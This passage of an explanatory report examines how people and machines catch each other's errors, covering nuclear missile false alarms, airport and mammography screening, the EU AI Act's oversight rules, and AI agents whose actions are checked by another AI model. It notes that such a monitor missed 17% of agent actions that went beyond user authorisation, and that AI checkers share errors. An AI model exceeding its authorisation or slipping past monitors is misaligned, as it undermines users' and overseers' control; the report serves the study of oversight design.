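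Another approach is to return the work to the person from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, found that people monitored automation better when the system temporarily returned a task to them. This worked whether the timing followed a fixed model or depended on the person's performance. Bainbridge had similarly proposed in 1983 that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift.

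People can also commit to an answer before they see the machine's. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting AI advice. Participants using these methods followed wrong advice less often than those who simply received the advice with an explanation, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. Staff who are allowed to choose their own tools may therefore avoid the useful ones.

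When false alarms are frequent, Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag that sets off the explosives detector to a second search, rather than letting the screener decide. The screener would still inspect the image for guns, knives and any bombs the software had missed. This prevents screeners from ignoring true alarms, but the detector must produce few enough false alarms that the checkpoint can search every flagged bag. The researchers haven't yet tested whether it also prevents the missed knives.

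Companies can reduce approval fatigue by asking users fewer questions. In 2025 Anthropic reported that confining its agent to a restricted part of the computer, where it could do little harm, cut permission requests by 84% in the company's own use. In 2026 it introduced an automatic mode in which another AI model decides what to block. In the company's tests, that model blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions by mistake and missed 17% of a small set of real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Nobody can tell whether this is an improvement without a miss rate for people reviewing the same actions. But the company can at least monitor the model's miss rate and try to reduce it, while most organisations don't know the miss rate of their human reviewers.

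Employers could get the same information by planting known faults among an agent's results, as airports do with fictional threats. Gan and Gan recommend regular tests of this kind, both with and without the automated checker. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures because operators would stop trusting it. Her warning applies mainly to tests that people can't tell from real breakdowns, so it matters less for threat image projection, which identifies its fictional threats. In the coding experiment, people fixed 28% of silent faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing the results of their earlier work. Practice may explain part of that gain, and people's confidence was no more accurate than before.

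Some industries already require practice. To keep an active licence, an American reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role every three months, and pass an operating test every year. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. These rules require hours and events more than they test whether people can spot a fault. In 2016 government auditors found that the US Federal Aviation Administration had no process for ensuring that pilots who used automation kept up their manual flying, and could not easily find out how often they flew by hand.

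### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many used in medicine, policing and essential services. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
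- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the law calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it has done
- stop it safely, for example with a stop button.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The list covers most of the problems that researchers have found, and it is unusual for a law to name a psychological bias. But the law requires that people be able to oversee the system, without setting a standard for how many of its errors they must catch. A company could provide clear displays, a stop button and a course on automation bias, and its reviewers could still miss most silent faults. Making people aware of the bias is also the weakest of the remedies, since instructions and warnings haven't been enough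 to prevent it in experiments. Gan and Gan add that the law doesn't specify how overseers should stay competent when the AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that they have.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Separate confirmation matters because two people who look at the same screen together may each rely on the other.

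The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Missile-warning crews therefore get no protection from Article 14.

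## What does the record of nuclear missile warning show?

Governments have made separate promises about AI and nuclear weapons, and people who debate those promises often cite a few false alarms from the Cold War and its aftermath. They disagree about whether these were cases of officers wisely overruling a faulty computer or of human mistakes that could have started a war.

### From the satellite to the president

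*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two American senators, describes how a warning travelled at the time. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine shortly after launch, and ground radars detected the missile some minutes later. Computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command inside a mountain in Colorado, analysed the data and sent the results to the Pentagon, the Pentagon's backup, and Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and one type of radar also sent their data directly to all four command posts.

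The officers on duty then conferred by telephone. In a missile display conference, they decided whether the signs could mean a threat to North America. If so, a threat assessment conference brought in senior commanders, who could order precautions such as preparing aircraft for take-off. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but by 1980 nobody had ever called one.

These steps had to happen very quickly. Most of the figures below come from the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

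| Stage | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Flight of a land-based missile from the Soviet Union | about 30 |
| Time left when satellites report it | 25–30 |
| Time left when the northern radars report it | about 15 |
| Radar warning of a launch from a submarine near the coast | 3–7 |
| President's time to order retaliation, as the national security adviser understood it | 3–7 |

Waiting for radar to confirm a satellite report therefore uses up about half of the available time. The United States accepts this delay because the two kinds of sensor are prone to different errors. Sunlight can look like rocket exhaust in satellite data but doesn't produce a radar echo. Space debris can look like a missile on radar, but it has no burning engine for a satellite to detect. Suppose each system falsely reported an attack in one hour out of 10,000. Either one alone would give a false alarm about every 14 months,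 but if their faults were independent, both would give one in the same hour only about once in 11,000 years. This protection disappears if a single computer combines the data and makes an error of its own.

### How often the alarm went off

Hart and Goldwater give official counts for the 18 months to the end of June 1980. NORAD and the other command posts held 3,703 routine display conferences. They held another 147 conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America, about one every four days. Four alarms escalated to a threat assessment conference.

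One of the four involved a real launch. The Soviet Union fired four missiles from submarines in a training exercise, and one seemed to be heading for the United States. In another, on 3 October 1979, a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile launched off the coast of Oregon. The Pentagon called Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, at 4 a.m. Odom later said the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

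The other two came from NORAD's own computers. NORAD thought that its equipment transmitted false information two or three times a year, but it kept no records of this before June 1980. In 1985 the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that false events were still occurring at NORAD. There is no comparable Soviet count. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) describes the documentary evidence as virtually nonexistent, though he is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are known.

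### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack of about 1,400 missiles. The data came from a software-testing simulation and had somehow reached the live warning display. As designed, the computer automatically passed the warning to the other command posts. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, without the president aboard.

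Defence Secretary Harold Brown described what happened next in a memo to President Carter, included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed that something was wrong. The screen showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars, which were working normally, had detected no missiles and the satellites had detected no launches. The officers dismissed the alarm in less than six minutes, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes.

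Some later accounts make the incident sound worse. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says American bombers and missiles went on full alert, and Smith, in *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, says the command centres notified the president. But Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. Although Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, he was writing within two weeks of the event and had access to the records.

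Investigators never established exactly what went wrong. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander wrote that they couldn't reproduce the failure and that human error, computer error or both might have caused it. NORAD had also taken a known risk, since it had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing and been refused for lack of funds.

Brown assured Carter that new rules had eliminated the possibility of a recurrence. But test data passed as real twice more, on 5 and 6 March 1980, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). The first time, a radar's computer treated a simulated target as real. The second time, someone set a switch wrongly at a satellite ground station in Australia. One memo attributes this error to the operator there, and another to a wrong order from an operator at Buckley. The crews recognised both errors immediately. NORAD eventually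 got a separate $16 million test site.

### June 1980: a faulty chip

At 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, and then 200. The duty officers telephoned NORAD, whose own screens showed no missiles. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) reports that six minutes after the first warning, the screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles, and that a screen at the Pentagon later showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed.

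The officers realised within minutes that the data was false. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the command posts were seeing different attacks, but it still took about half an hour to stand everybody down. The threat assessment conference had started launch preparations for the Pacific commander's airborne command post, which took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat.

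The cause was a faulty chip, reported to cost 46 cents, in a device that prepared NORAD's outgoing messages. NORAD constantly tested its lines by sending messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD couldn't see what it was sending to the other command posts, and the GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) found that the software didn't check outgoing messages well enough. On 6 June, while engineers were trying to reproduce the fault, the device sent another false warning. The bomber crews started their engines again, even though NORAD had installed a program to prevent a repeat.

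One of these alarms is probably the source of a famous story about Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Robert Gates, a former colleague, heard the story from Brzezinski and told it in his memoirs. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date seems more likely because that alarm came at the right time of night and Odom described listening to the Pentagon's conference call.

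### September 1983: five missiles that were sunlight

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command at the satellite control centre south of Moscow. Chatham House, a London think tank, has reconstructed his decision, mainly from interviews he gave years later.

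The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov found this suspicious, because the system wasn't supposed to be capable of such certainty under those conditions. He had spent weeks helping to debug the main computer and knew that the satellites were unreliable. His crew couldn't confirm the launches by eye, and radar provided no supporting evidence. He also thought that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles from a single base. He reported a false alarm, though he later said he had thought there was a 50% chance that the attack was real. No missiles arrived, and investigators concluded that the satellites had detected reflected sunlight.

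Petrov's superiors may already have known about the warning, since the system may have sent it to the general staff automatically. A report from Petrov that the attack was real would also not have been an order to fire. According to Podvig, the general staff would have had to contact the political and military leaders, who could then have issued a preliminary command that made a launch order physically possible. They planned to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before ordering a launch, and they might not have retaliated against a single missile. Petrov's decision probably removed a real danger, but the claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war assumes that every later safeguard would have failed.

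### January 1995: a real rocket and a lost message

Shortly after dawn on 25 January 1995, a Russian radar detected a rocket rising from the coast of Norway. It carried instruments for studying the northern lights, but it was larger than Norway's usual research rockets and looked on radar like a missile fired from an American submarine. Norway had notified Russia weeks before, but the message hadn't reached the radar crew.

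The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The Russians tracked the rocket until it was clear the rocket wasn't heading for Russia, and it came down near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch. Russia's satellites helped little because they had been designed to watch missile fields in the United States rather than the sea off Norway.

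Unlike the other alarms, this one resulted from an administrative failure rather than a technical fault, because the radar had detected a real rocket. The danger is harder to judge, since no official record is public and Yeltsin may have exaggerated. Some Russians suspected that he was trying to distract attention from the war in Chechnya. The briefcase could also transmit only the preliminary command, not an order to launch.

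### Did people save the day?

Hart and Goldwater thought that the electronics produced false information in June 1980 and "the human part correctly evaluated it". In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that such safeguards would catch every false alert, whatever its cause.

In the two American cases, officers succeeded mostly because they could see what the satellites and radars were reporting. Comparing a screen with the sensor data behind it doesn't take rare judgment, and a simple program could do it. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) argues that the most important job of the American warning satellites had been to assure leaders that nobody had launched anything. Petrov had much less independent evidence, so his case better supports human judgment, but the account of it rests largely on one man's memory. One of his main reasons for doubting the alarm was that he expected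 a real attack to be enormous. That reasoning would have misled him in Colorado in 1979, because the simulated attack there was enormous.

The record also can't show how well crews would recognise a real attack, because there has never been one. An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would have been right every time. Brown worried that repeated false alarms could lead people to ignore a true one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers who were so good at spotting stray data could have coped with a real attack that began with stray data.

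A long run of harmless alarms doesn't prove that the danger was small either. If each of the 147 possible threats in those 18 months had carried a 2% chance of disaster, there would still have been a 5% chance that none led to one. Few people think the risk was that high, but the clean record alone can't rule it out. The record is also biased, because an alarm that led to nuclear war might have left nobody to study the record.

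Disasters smaller than a nuclear war leave survivors to investigate them. On 1 September 1983, less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, Soviet air defences mistook a Korean airliner for an American reconnaissance plane and shot it down, killing all 269 people on board. Like the crew of the Vincennes, they fatally misidentified an ambiguous aircraft.

The political scientist Scott Sagan has criticised Brown's confidence on other grounds. He argues that officers might have reacted far more strongly if one of the false alarms had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a crisis between the two countries. He also thinks that blaming a cheap chip or a misplaced tape let officials avoid admitting that they had designed the system badly.

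### Were people the weak link?

Engineers, technicians and officials made mistakes that helped cause some of the alarms. They ran tests on a live warning system, set a switch wrongly and failed to pass on Norway's message. But there is no evidence that a tired or inattentive watcher caused any of the four alarms.

Fatigue may still have played a part that nobody recorded. The alarms of 3 June 1980 and 26 September 1983 both came in the middle of the night, and Hart and Goldwater's report doesn't mention sleep or shift length. But computers do most of the detecting in missile warning, and even an exhausted officer would notice a screen showing 2,000 missiles. Fatigue is more likely to affect how well officers judge a warning, and four cases are far too few to measure that.

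Expectations could have done more harm. In 1983 Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack, and Chatham House points out that this fear made the satellite warning more believable. Petrov's own expectations inclined him to doubt it. The case is therefore a poor example of bias causing an error, but it does show how much could depend on the beliefs of the person on duty, and Petrov was on duty that night only because a colleague was ill.

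Most of the fixes were also ordinary engineering. Besides building the test site, NORAD changed the format of its line checks, added checks on outgoing messages and installed a screen that showed what it was sending. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's warnings with the sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

### Would AI prevent false alarms?

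Some people expect software to recognise harmless signals better and to combine more sources of evidence. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI would improve commanders' decisions but must never make them. Even Rautenbach, who opposes using machine learning in nuclear command, accepts that it could prevent some close calls.

The four alarms suggest that the benefit of automation would depend on the cause of the false alarm. A system trained on enough examples of reflected sunlight might have dismissed the 1983 warning. In 1995, an ordinary database that matched radar tracks with announced launches would have been enough. A better detector wouldn't have helped in June 1980, because the chip corrupted the messages after the computers had correctly found no attack. A program that received the 1979 simulation data as if it were real would probably have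 reported an attack, unless it also checked the sensors directly.

The main worry about automation is misplaced trust. Petrov doubted his computer because he knew its faults. If a new system raised a false alarm only once in 20 years, an officer would have much less reason to doubt it on the day it was wrong. Chatham House expects more automation regardless, and recommends that duty officers understand how their systems work and learn to question them. It argues that programmers could write software to treat five missiles as an unlikely first strike, but couldn't anticipate every situation.

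People also disagree about whether faster analysis would give leaders a few more minutes to think or encourage armed forces to plan for faster retaliation. In 2019 the American defence scholars Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that new weapons might leave a president too little time to respond, and that the United States should consider a system that could retaliate automatically. The Soviet Union discussed a similar idea in the 1980s. Its Perimeter system could send launch orders directly to missile silos if the leadership had been destroyed, but the documents Podvig cites show that it never operated without a human decision.

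Faster warning is most dangerous if a government is prepared to launch before any warhead has landed. Russia's nuclear doctrine has mentioned this option since 2020, and a 2024 revision extended it to cases where Russia has reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig thinks Russia may have chosen the wording to keep opponents uncertain and that its basic procedures probably haven't changed.

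### What governments have promised

In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Russia wasn't part of that agreement. A month later, an American defence law made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons requires deliberate human action.

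In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. The resolution isn't legally binding, and the United States and Russia voted against it. The 2022 commitments and the agreement between Biden and Xi aren't treaties, and they don't allow one country to inspect another's systems.

The agreement between Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a country could keep to it while software did all the detecting and assessing of possible attacks. The American promise of 2022 also covers missile warning, because a warning informs the president's decision, but it doesn't specify what the human in the loop must be able to see. In 1979 and 1980, officers caught the errors because the sensor data reached them separately from the computer's conclusions. None of these promises requires that officers get the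 data separately.

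## How do human and machine errors combine?

Whether people and machines catch each other's errors depends on what information each has, which cases each evaluates, and which of them can raise or cancel an alarm.

Suppose a person misses 20% of targets and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless cases, while a machine misses 30% and raises a false alarm on 10%. The machine may still be worth having, even though it is worse on both counts. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so the targets the machine misses are no harder for the person than any others.

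### Four ways to divide the work

| Arrangement | Targets missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 20% | 5% |
| Machine sorts, person reads only what it flags | 44% | 0.5% |
| Both judge every case, either can raise the alarm | 6% | 14.5% |
| Both judge every case, another person settles disagreements | 14% | 1.2% |
| Machine advises, person decides | depends on the person | depends on the person |
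| Machine decides alone | 30% | 10% |

When the machine sorts the cases, the person can reject its false alarms but can't recover the targets it clears. The machine clears 30% of targets and the person misses a fifth of the other 70%, so together they miss 44%. A sorting machine therefore needs a much looser criterion than this one. If it cleared only 2% of targets, the total miss rate would be just under 22%. The person would also see targets more often among the remaining cases, which should reduce the low-prevalence effect. Cutting the person's miss rate from 20% to 18% would make up for the machine's misses. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* describes a version with two thresholds, in which the AI handles the mammograms it scores as clearly normal or clearly suspicious and refers the uncertain ones to a radiologist.

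When a person and a machine both judge every case and either can raise the alarm, they miss fewer targets but raise more false alarms. Only 6% of targets (0.2 × 0.3) escape both, but the false alarm rate is 14.5% (1 − 0.95 × 0.9). If both have to agree before anyone acts, the figures are the same as for sorting. Waiting for radar to confirm a satellite's missile warning is an example of this second rule.

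Hospitals often let another person settle disagreements. The table assumes that this person makes errors at the same rates as the first, which is optimistic because disputed cases are probably harder. In the studies pooled in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, the effect of using AI as an independent reader ranged from a 20% decrease in the number of women recalled to a 90% increase, depending partly on the rule for settling disagreements.

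*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a more cautious design, in which two people read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result and a third settles any disagreement. If they decide against a recall but the AI flags the mammogram for one, a panel of senior readers reviews it. The AI can't cancel a recall, so it can cause a miss only if readers become less careful because they know the AI is also checking.

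When the machine advises and the person decides, neither kind of error cancels automatically. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, split the misses into two parts:

misses = (share of targets the machine marks × share of those the person misses) + (share the machine fails to mark × share of those the person misses)

Suppose a machine correctly marks 70% of targets, and a person working alone misses 20%. If the person accepts every correct mark and searches for unmarked targets as carefully as before, the two together miss 6% of targets (0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.2). If the person rejects one correct mark in ten, they miss 13%. If the person also misses 60% of the unmarked targets, they miss 25%, which is more than the person would miss alone.

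When the machine decides alone, the person's errors no longer matter, but the machine misses the targets that only the person would have found. In baggage screening, though, "automatic decision" usually means that every bag the machine flags goes straight to a second search, while a screener still inspects the other images. Either can send a bag to be searched, so one can catch a target that the other misses.

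### Why 6% is probably too low

The 6% figure depends on independence. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for how often two judges make the same error. If they miss shares a and b of the targets, and their misses have correlation r, then:

missed by both = ab + r × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

If the person misses 20% of targets, the machine misses 30%, and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, both miss the same target 15% of the time. This joint miss rate can't exceed the person's own 20%, which it reaches at a correlation of about 0.76. The machine then adds no detections, because it misses every target that the person misses.

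The person's and the machine's errors can have a correlation of 0.5 even if neither influences the other. Strigini and colleagues explain that such a correlation can arise because some cases are hard for both. Suppose a quarter of the targets are hard, such as weapons buried under other objects. The person misses 65% of these and 5% of the rest, while the machine misses 90% of these and 10% of the rest. Overall, the person still misses 20% of targets and the machine 30%, but now both miss the same 15%.

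Different weaknesses have the opposite effect. If the machine found all the targets that are hard for the person and missed 40% of the others, its overall miss rate would still be 30%, but only 1.5% of targets would be missed by both. Even if it missed 60% of the others, or 45% of all targets, only about 2% would be missed by both. A buyer who chooses the detector with the best overall score may therefore reject one that would work better alongside a person.

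Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of language models judge whether claims were true. In one test, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. The person and machine in the example would both miss 13% of targets at the higher correlation and 11% at the lower, though the misses of a person and a machine may be more or less alike than those of two machines. Choosing models from different families hardly reduced the share of false claims that both accepted, because the models' individual error rates mattered too. A company that uses one AI model to check another therefore shouldn't assume that buying from a different developer will prevent shared errors.

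People may also relax when they have a machine to rely on. If the machine misses 30% of targets and the person misses 60% of those, 18% of all targets escape, even if every correct alarm leads to action. If the person misses two-thirds of what the machine misses, 20% escape, and adding the machine no longer reduces misses.

Marks on a screen may help less than the 6% suggests for another reason. A mark helps someone notice an object, but the person still has to recognise it as a target. Suppose half of the person's misses come from not noticing the target and half from noticing it and deciding it is harmless. A machine that independently marks 70% of targets would reduce the first kind from 10% to 3%, but total misses would fall only from 20% to about 14%, because the person would still dismiss some of the newly marked targets. Screeners looking for rare threats make both kinds of mistake,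 so the distinction matters at airports.

### Testing a claimed safety gain

In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) uses the 6% figure to estimate how AI could improve safety. Researchers had tested AI models on recognising laboratory hazards and concluded that they were unsafe to deploy because none passed 70% accuracy. Radpour objects that a person who finds 80% of hazards and an AI that finds 70% would together find 94% and miss 6%. The paper calls this improvement of 14 percentage points over the person alone "a net safety gain".

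Radpour is right that a machine doesn't have to be better than a person to be useful. Even if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the pair's miss rate is about 5 percentage points lower than the person's alone. But Radpour multiplies the two miss rates, assuming that an advisory system's errors will be largely independent of people's lapses. Radpour mentions complacency and says that the most dangerous errors are correlated ones, but leaves both out of the figures. The clinical evidence in the paper also suggests a smaller effect. In one study it cites, AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%, whereas an independent check that caught 70% of them would have reduced them to less than 7%.

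The paper also claims a gain of 35 points for a tired person on a night shift who finds only half of the hazards. This gain is less vulnerable to complacency. Even if the tired person left everything to the machine, misses would fall from 50% to 30%, provided that someone acted on every alarm. But the 50% is an assumption, and a rested colleague who missed 20% would do better than the machine alone.

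Radpour also treats false alarms as "operational friction", much less serious than missed hazards, and leaves them out of the calculation. In the example, the false alarm rate rises from 5% to 14.5%, and whether that is acceptable depends on how rare the targets are.

### When are the extra alarms worth it?

Let p be the prevalence, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. If adding the machine lowers the miss rate by m and raises the false alarm rate by f, it saves p × m × M per case and costs (1 − p) × f × F. Leaving aside the price of the machine and any labour it saves, it is worth adding when:

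M ÷ F > ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (f ÷ m)

The right-hand side is also the number of extra false alarms for each extra target found. If one case in 1,000 contains a target and the false alarm rate rises to 14.5%, the results are:

| The person's and machine's misses | Missed by both | A miss must cost at least |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6% | 680 false alarms |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 15% | 1,960 false alarms |
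| Person misses 60% of what the machine misses | 18% | 4,750 false alarms |
| Person misses two-thirds of what the machine misses | 20% | no price is high enough |

Avoiding one missed bomb could easily justify 4,750 second looks at an X-ray image, but perhaps not 4,750 armed police responses. The table slightly overstates the combined false-alarm rate if the person and machine tend to raise false alarms on the same cases. With a correlation of 0.5 between their false alarms, the rate would be about 11%. However, the formula includes only the direct burden of each alarm, and people who see too many false alarms start to ignore the true ones.

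### On-screen alarms and automatic decisions

Several experiments have tested whether screeners should have the final say. *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) tested 98 professional screeners, who looked for bombs, guns and knives hidden inside electronic devices. Some screened devices in separate trays, with or without a machine that marked possible explosives. Others screened devices left inside bags, with the machine's help. The machine marked 12 of the 16 bombs, and the screeners knew its hit and false alarm rates.

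| | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked bombs that screeners ignored | 42% | 54% |
| Unmarked bombs that screeners missed | 60% | 82% |
| Bombs found by screener and machine, from the formula above | 54% | 39% |
| Bombs found if every marked item were searched | 85% | 80% |

The machine helped screeners find more bombs in the trays, but they still found far fewer than it had marked. The last row depends on the assumption that screeners would judge the unmarked images as they did in the experiment. Under the same assumption, searching every marked item would raise false alarms from about 9% to 18% of harmless trays, and from about 4% to 13% of harmless bags.

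Huegli and colleagues think screeners missed bombs the machine hadn't marked because they relied on it too much. Some of these bombs may also have been too hard to recognise, since the electronics hid their wires and detonators. Nobody inspected the bags without the machine, so the experiment can't show whether its help made screeners better or worse at finding these bombs.

In the 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, where the bombs weren't built into electronics, screeners caught most of the bombs the machine missed. Letting people make the final decision therefore does less harm when they can recognise the target themselves.

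Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, compared automatic decisions, on-screen alarms and no machine assistance, using screeners from two airports. Automatic decisions led to better detection than the other two, with slightly more false alarms. The machine substantially helped screeners with less than a year's experience, but it helped experienced screeners only in finding bare explosives, meaning explosive material without the other parts of a bomb.

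A similar difference appeared in mammography. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) reanalysed the decisions of 50 readers on 180 mammograms. They found that a machine's marks helped weaker readers but hindered stronger ones, effects that an average across all readers can hide.

Machines can also give more detailed advice than a simple alarm. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* compared two-level advice ("danger" or "safe") with four-level advice in a simulated subway checkpoint. With two levels, people got better at distinguishing threats from harmless items as the machine became more reliable. With four levels, they improved when reliability rose from 70% to 80% but got worse at 90%. The study had only six people at each reliability setting, so this pattern may be due to chance.

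The subway experiment also had an automatic condition, in which the machine hid the images it considered safe and showed people only the rest. This is sorting, so a threat gets through if either the machine or the person misses it, whereas in the airport version both have to miss it. The sensitivity analysis excluded this condition because people saw a different selection of images, so the experiment doesn't show whether automatic decisions are better.

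These experiments support sending every flagged bag to a second search. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) recommend giving screeners clear instructions on how to respond to alarms when fewer than half are true, as is the case at practically every airport.

### Systems that pass cases back and forth

In a method called learning to defer, a machine either judges a case itself or passes it to a person. Only one of them judges each case, so neither can catch the other's errors, and the overall miss rate is the average of their miss rates, weighted by the number of targets each receives. The method works best when they have different strengths. In the earlier example where the machine found every target that was hard for the person, a system that assigned cases perfectly would give those cases to the machine and the rest to the person. It would miss about 4% of targets, compared with 1.5% if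 both judged everything, but it would take less work. A real system has to predict which cases are hard.

Most systems that divide cases between a person and a machine assume that the person performs equally well all day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built FALCON, which also accounts for how many cases the person has already judged. It assumes that accuracy rises briefly as the person warms up, then falls along an S-shaped curve to a minimum. FALCON learns by trial and error when to give a case to the person, within a limit on the person's share of the work. It might give difficult images to a fresh expert, then give similar images to the machine once the expert tires.

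FALCON beat four other methods on all four image collections that Zhang and colleagues used, which included colon tissue and photographs of everyday objects. Its lead over the next best method was about 1 to 3 points on a 100-point score that averages accuracy over different divisions of the work. In a simulation where human accuracy dropped from over 90% to below 50% within 80 images, it led by about 4 points. When the simulated person stayed accurate, sharing the work had no clear advantage over using the person alone.

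These tests simulated both the fatigue curves and the human answers. The simulated person gets hard and easy images wrong equally often, so the tests leave out the overlap in errors that occurs when people and machines find the same images hard. The simulated fatigue also never eases during a session, so the tests can't compare FALCON with giving the person a break.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a curve from a 1997 study of mammogram readers, in which the share of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. The answers were still simulated, and the decline is much steeper than in the large Norwegian and English screening studies. Where performance falls as little as it did in those studies, a system like FALCON might make hardly any difference.

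### Comparing machines with the best human arrangement

A machine should be compared with the best arrangement of people that the same organisation could afford, including sensible shifts and breaks. The person in the example could find more targets by adopting a looser criterion. With a d′ of about 2.5, accepting a false alarm rate of 14.5% would reduce their miss rate from 20% to 8%, almost as low as the 6% for an independent person and machine. If evidence from targets varies twice as much as evidence from harmless cases, as it seemed to in baggage screening, their miss rate would be 13%, still lower than the 15% for a person and machine with correlated misses. People find it hard to keep to a looser criterion, but a fair comparison should let them try.

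The organisation could also hire another person of the same ability. If either can raise the alarm, the results are:

| Pair | Missed if independent | Missed at a correlation of 0.5 | False alarms if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 4% | 12% | 9.75% |
| Person and machine | 6% | 15% | 14.5% |

The two people do better in every column because the second person is more accurate than the machine. If the two people's misses have a correlation of 0.5, the machine can match the second person's contribution to detection only if its misses have a correlation of about 0.33 or lower with the first person's. The machine would still raise more false alarms than the second person, though it might cost much less than another salary.

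Many breast screening programmes already use two readers, which makes it easier to compare a reader and a machine with two readers. *A method for exploratory repeated-measures analysis applied to a breast-cancer screening study* (2012) describes CADET II, an English trial that made this comparison. Of its 31,057 mammograms, 28 in every 30 were read both ways, so differences between the women couldn't explain a difference in the results.

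Which person the machine replaces also matters. In the programme examined by *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, the second readers were more experienced and performed better than the first, so the researchers expected to find fewer cancers when AI replaced the second reader. The same software could look better in a trial where it replaces the weaker reader.

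## Has automation reduced errors in real monitoring work?

The best evidence that automation can reduce errors at work comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. A randomised trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), compared this with a system in which software helped the radiologists and decided whether one or two of them would read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites to one of the two methods. The analysis covers 105,915 of them.

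In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), the software sorted mammograms by giving each a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each mammogram that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read each of the rest. The radiologists saw the score from the start, but were told to turn on the software's marks around suspicious areas only after examining the image themselves. They were also told to recall women with scores in roughly the top 1%, unless the software had obviously raised a false alarm. They recalled only 39% of these women, so they weren't simply following the software's score.

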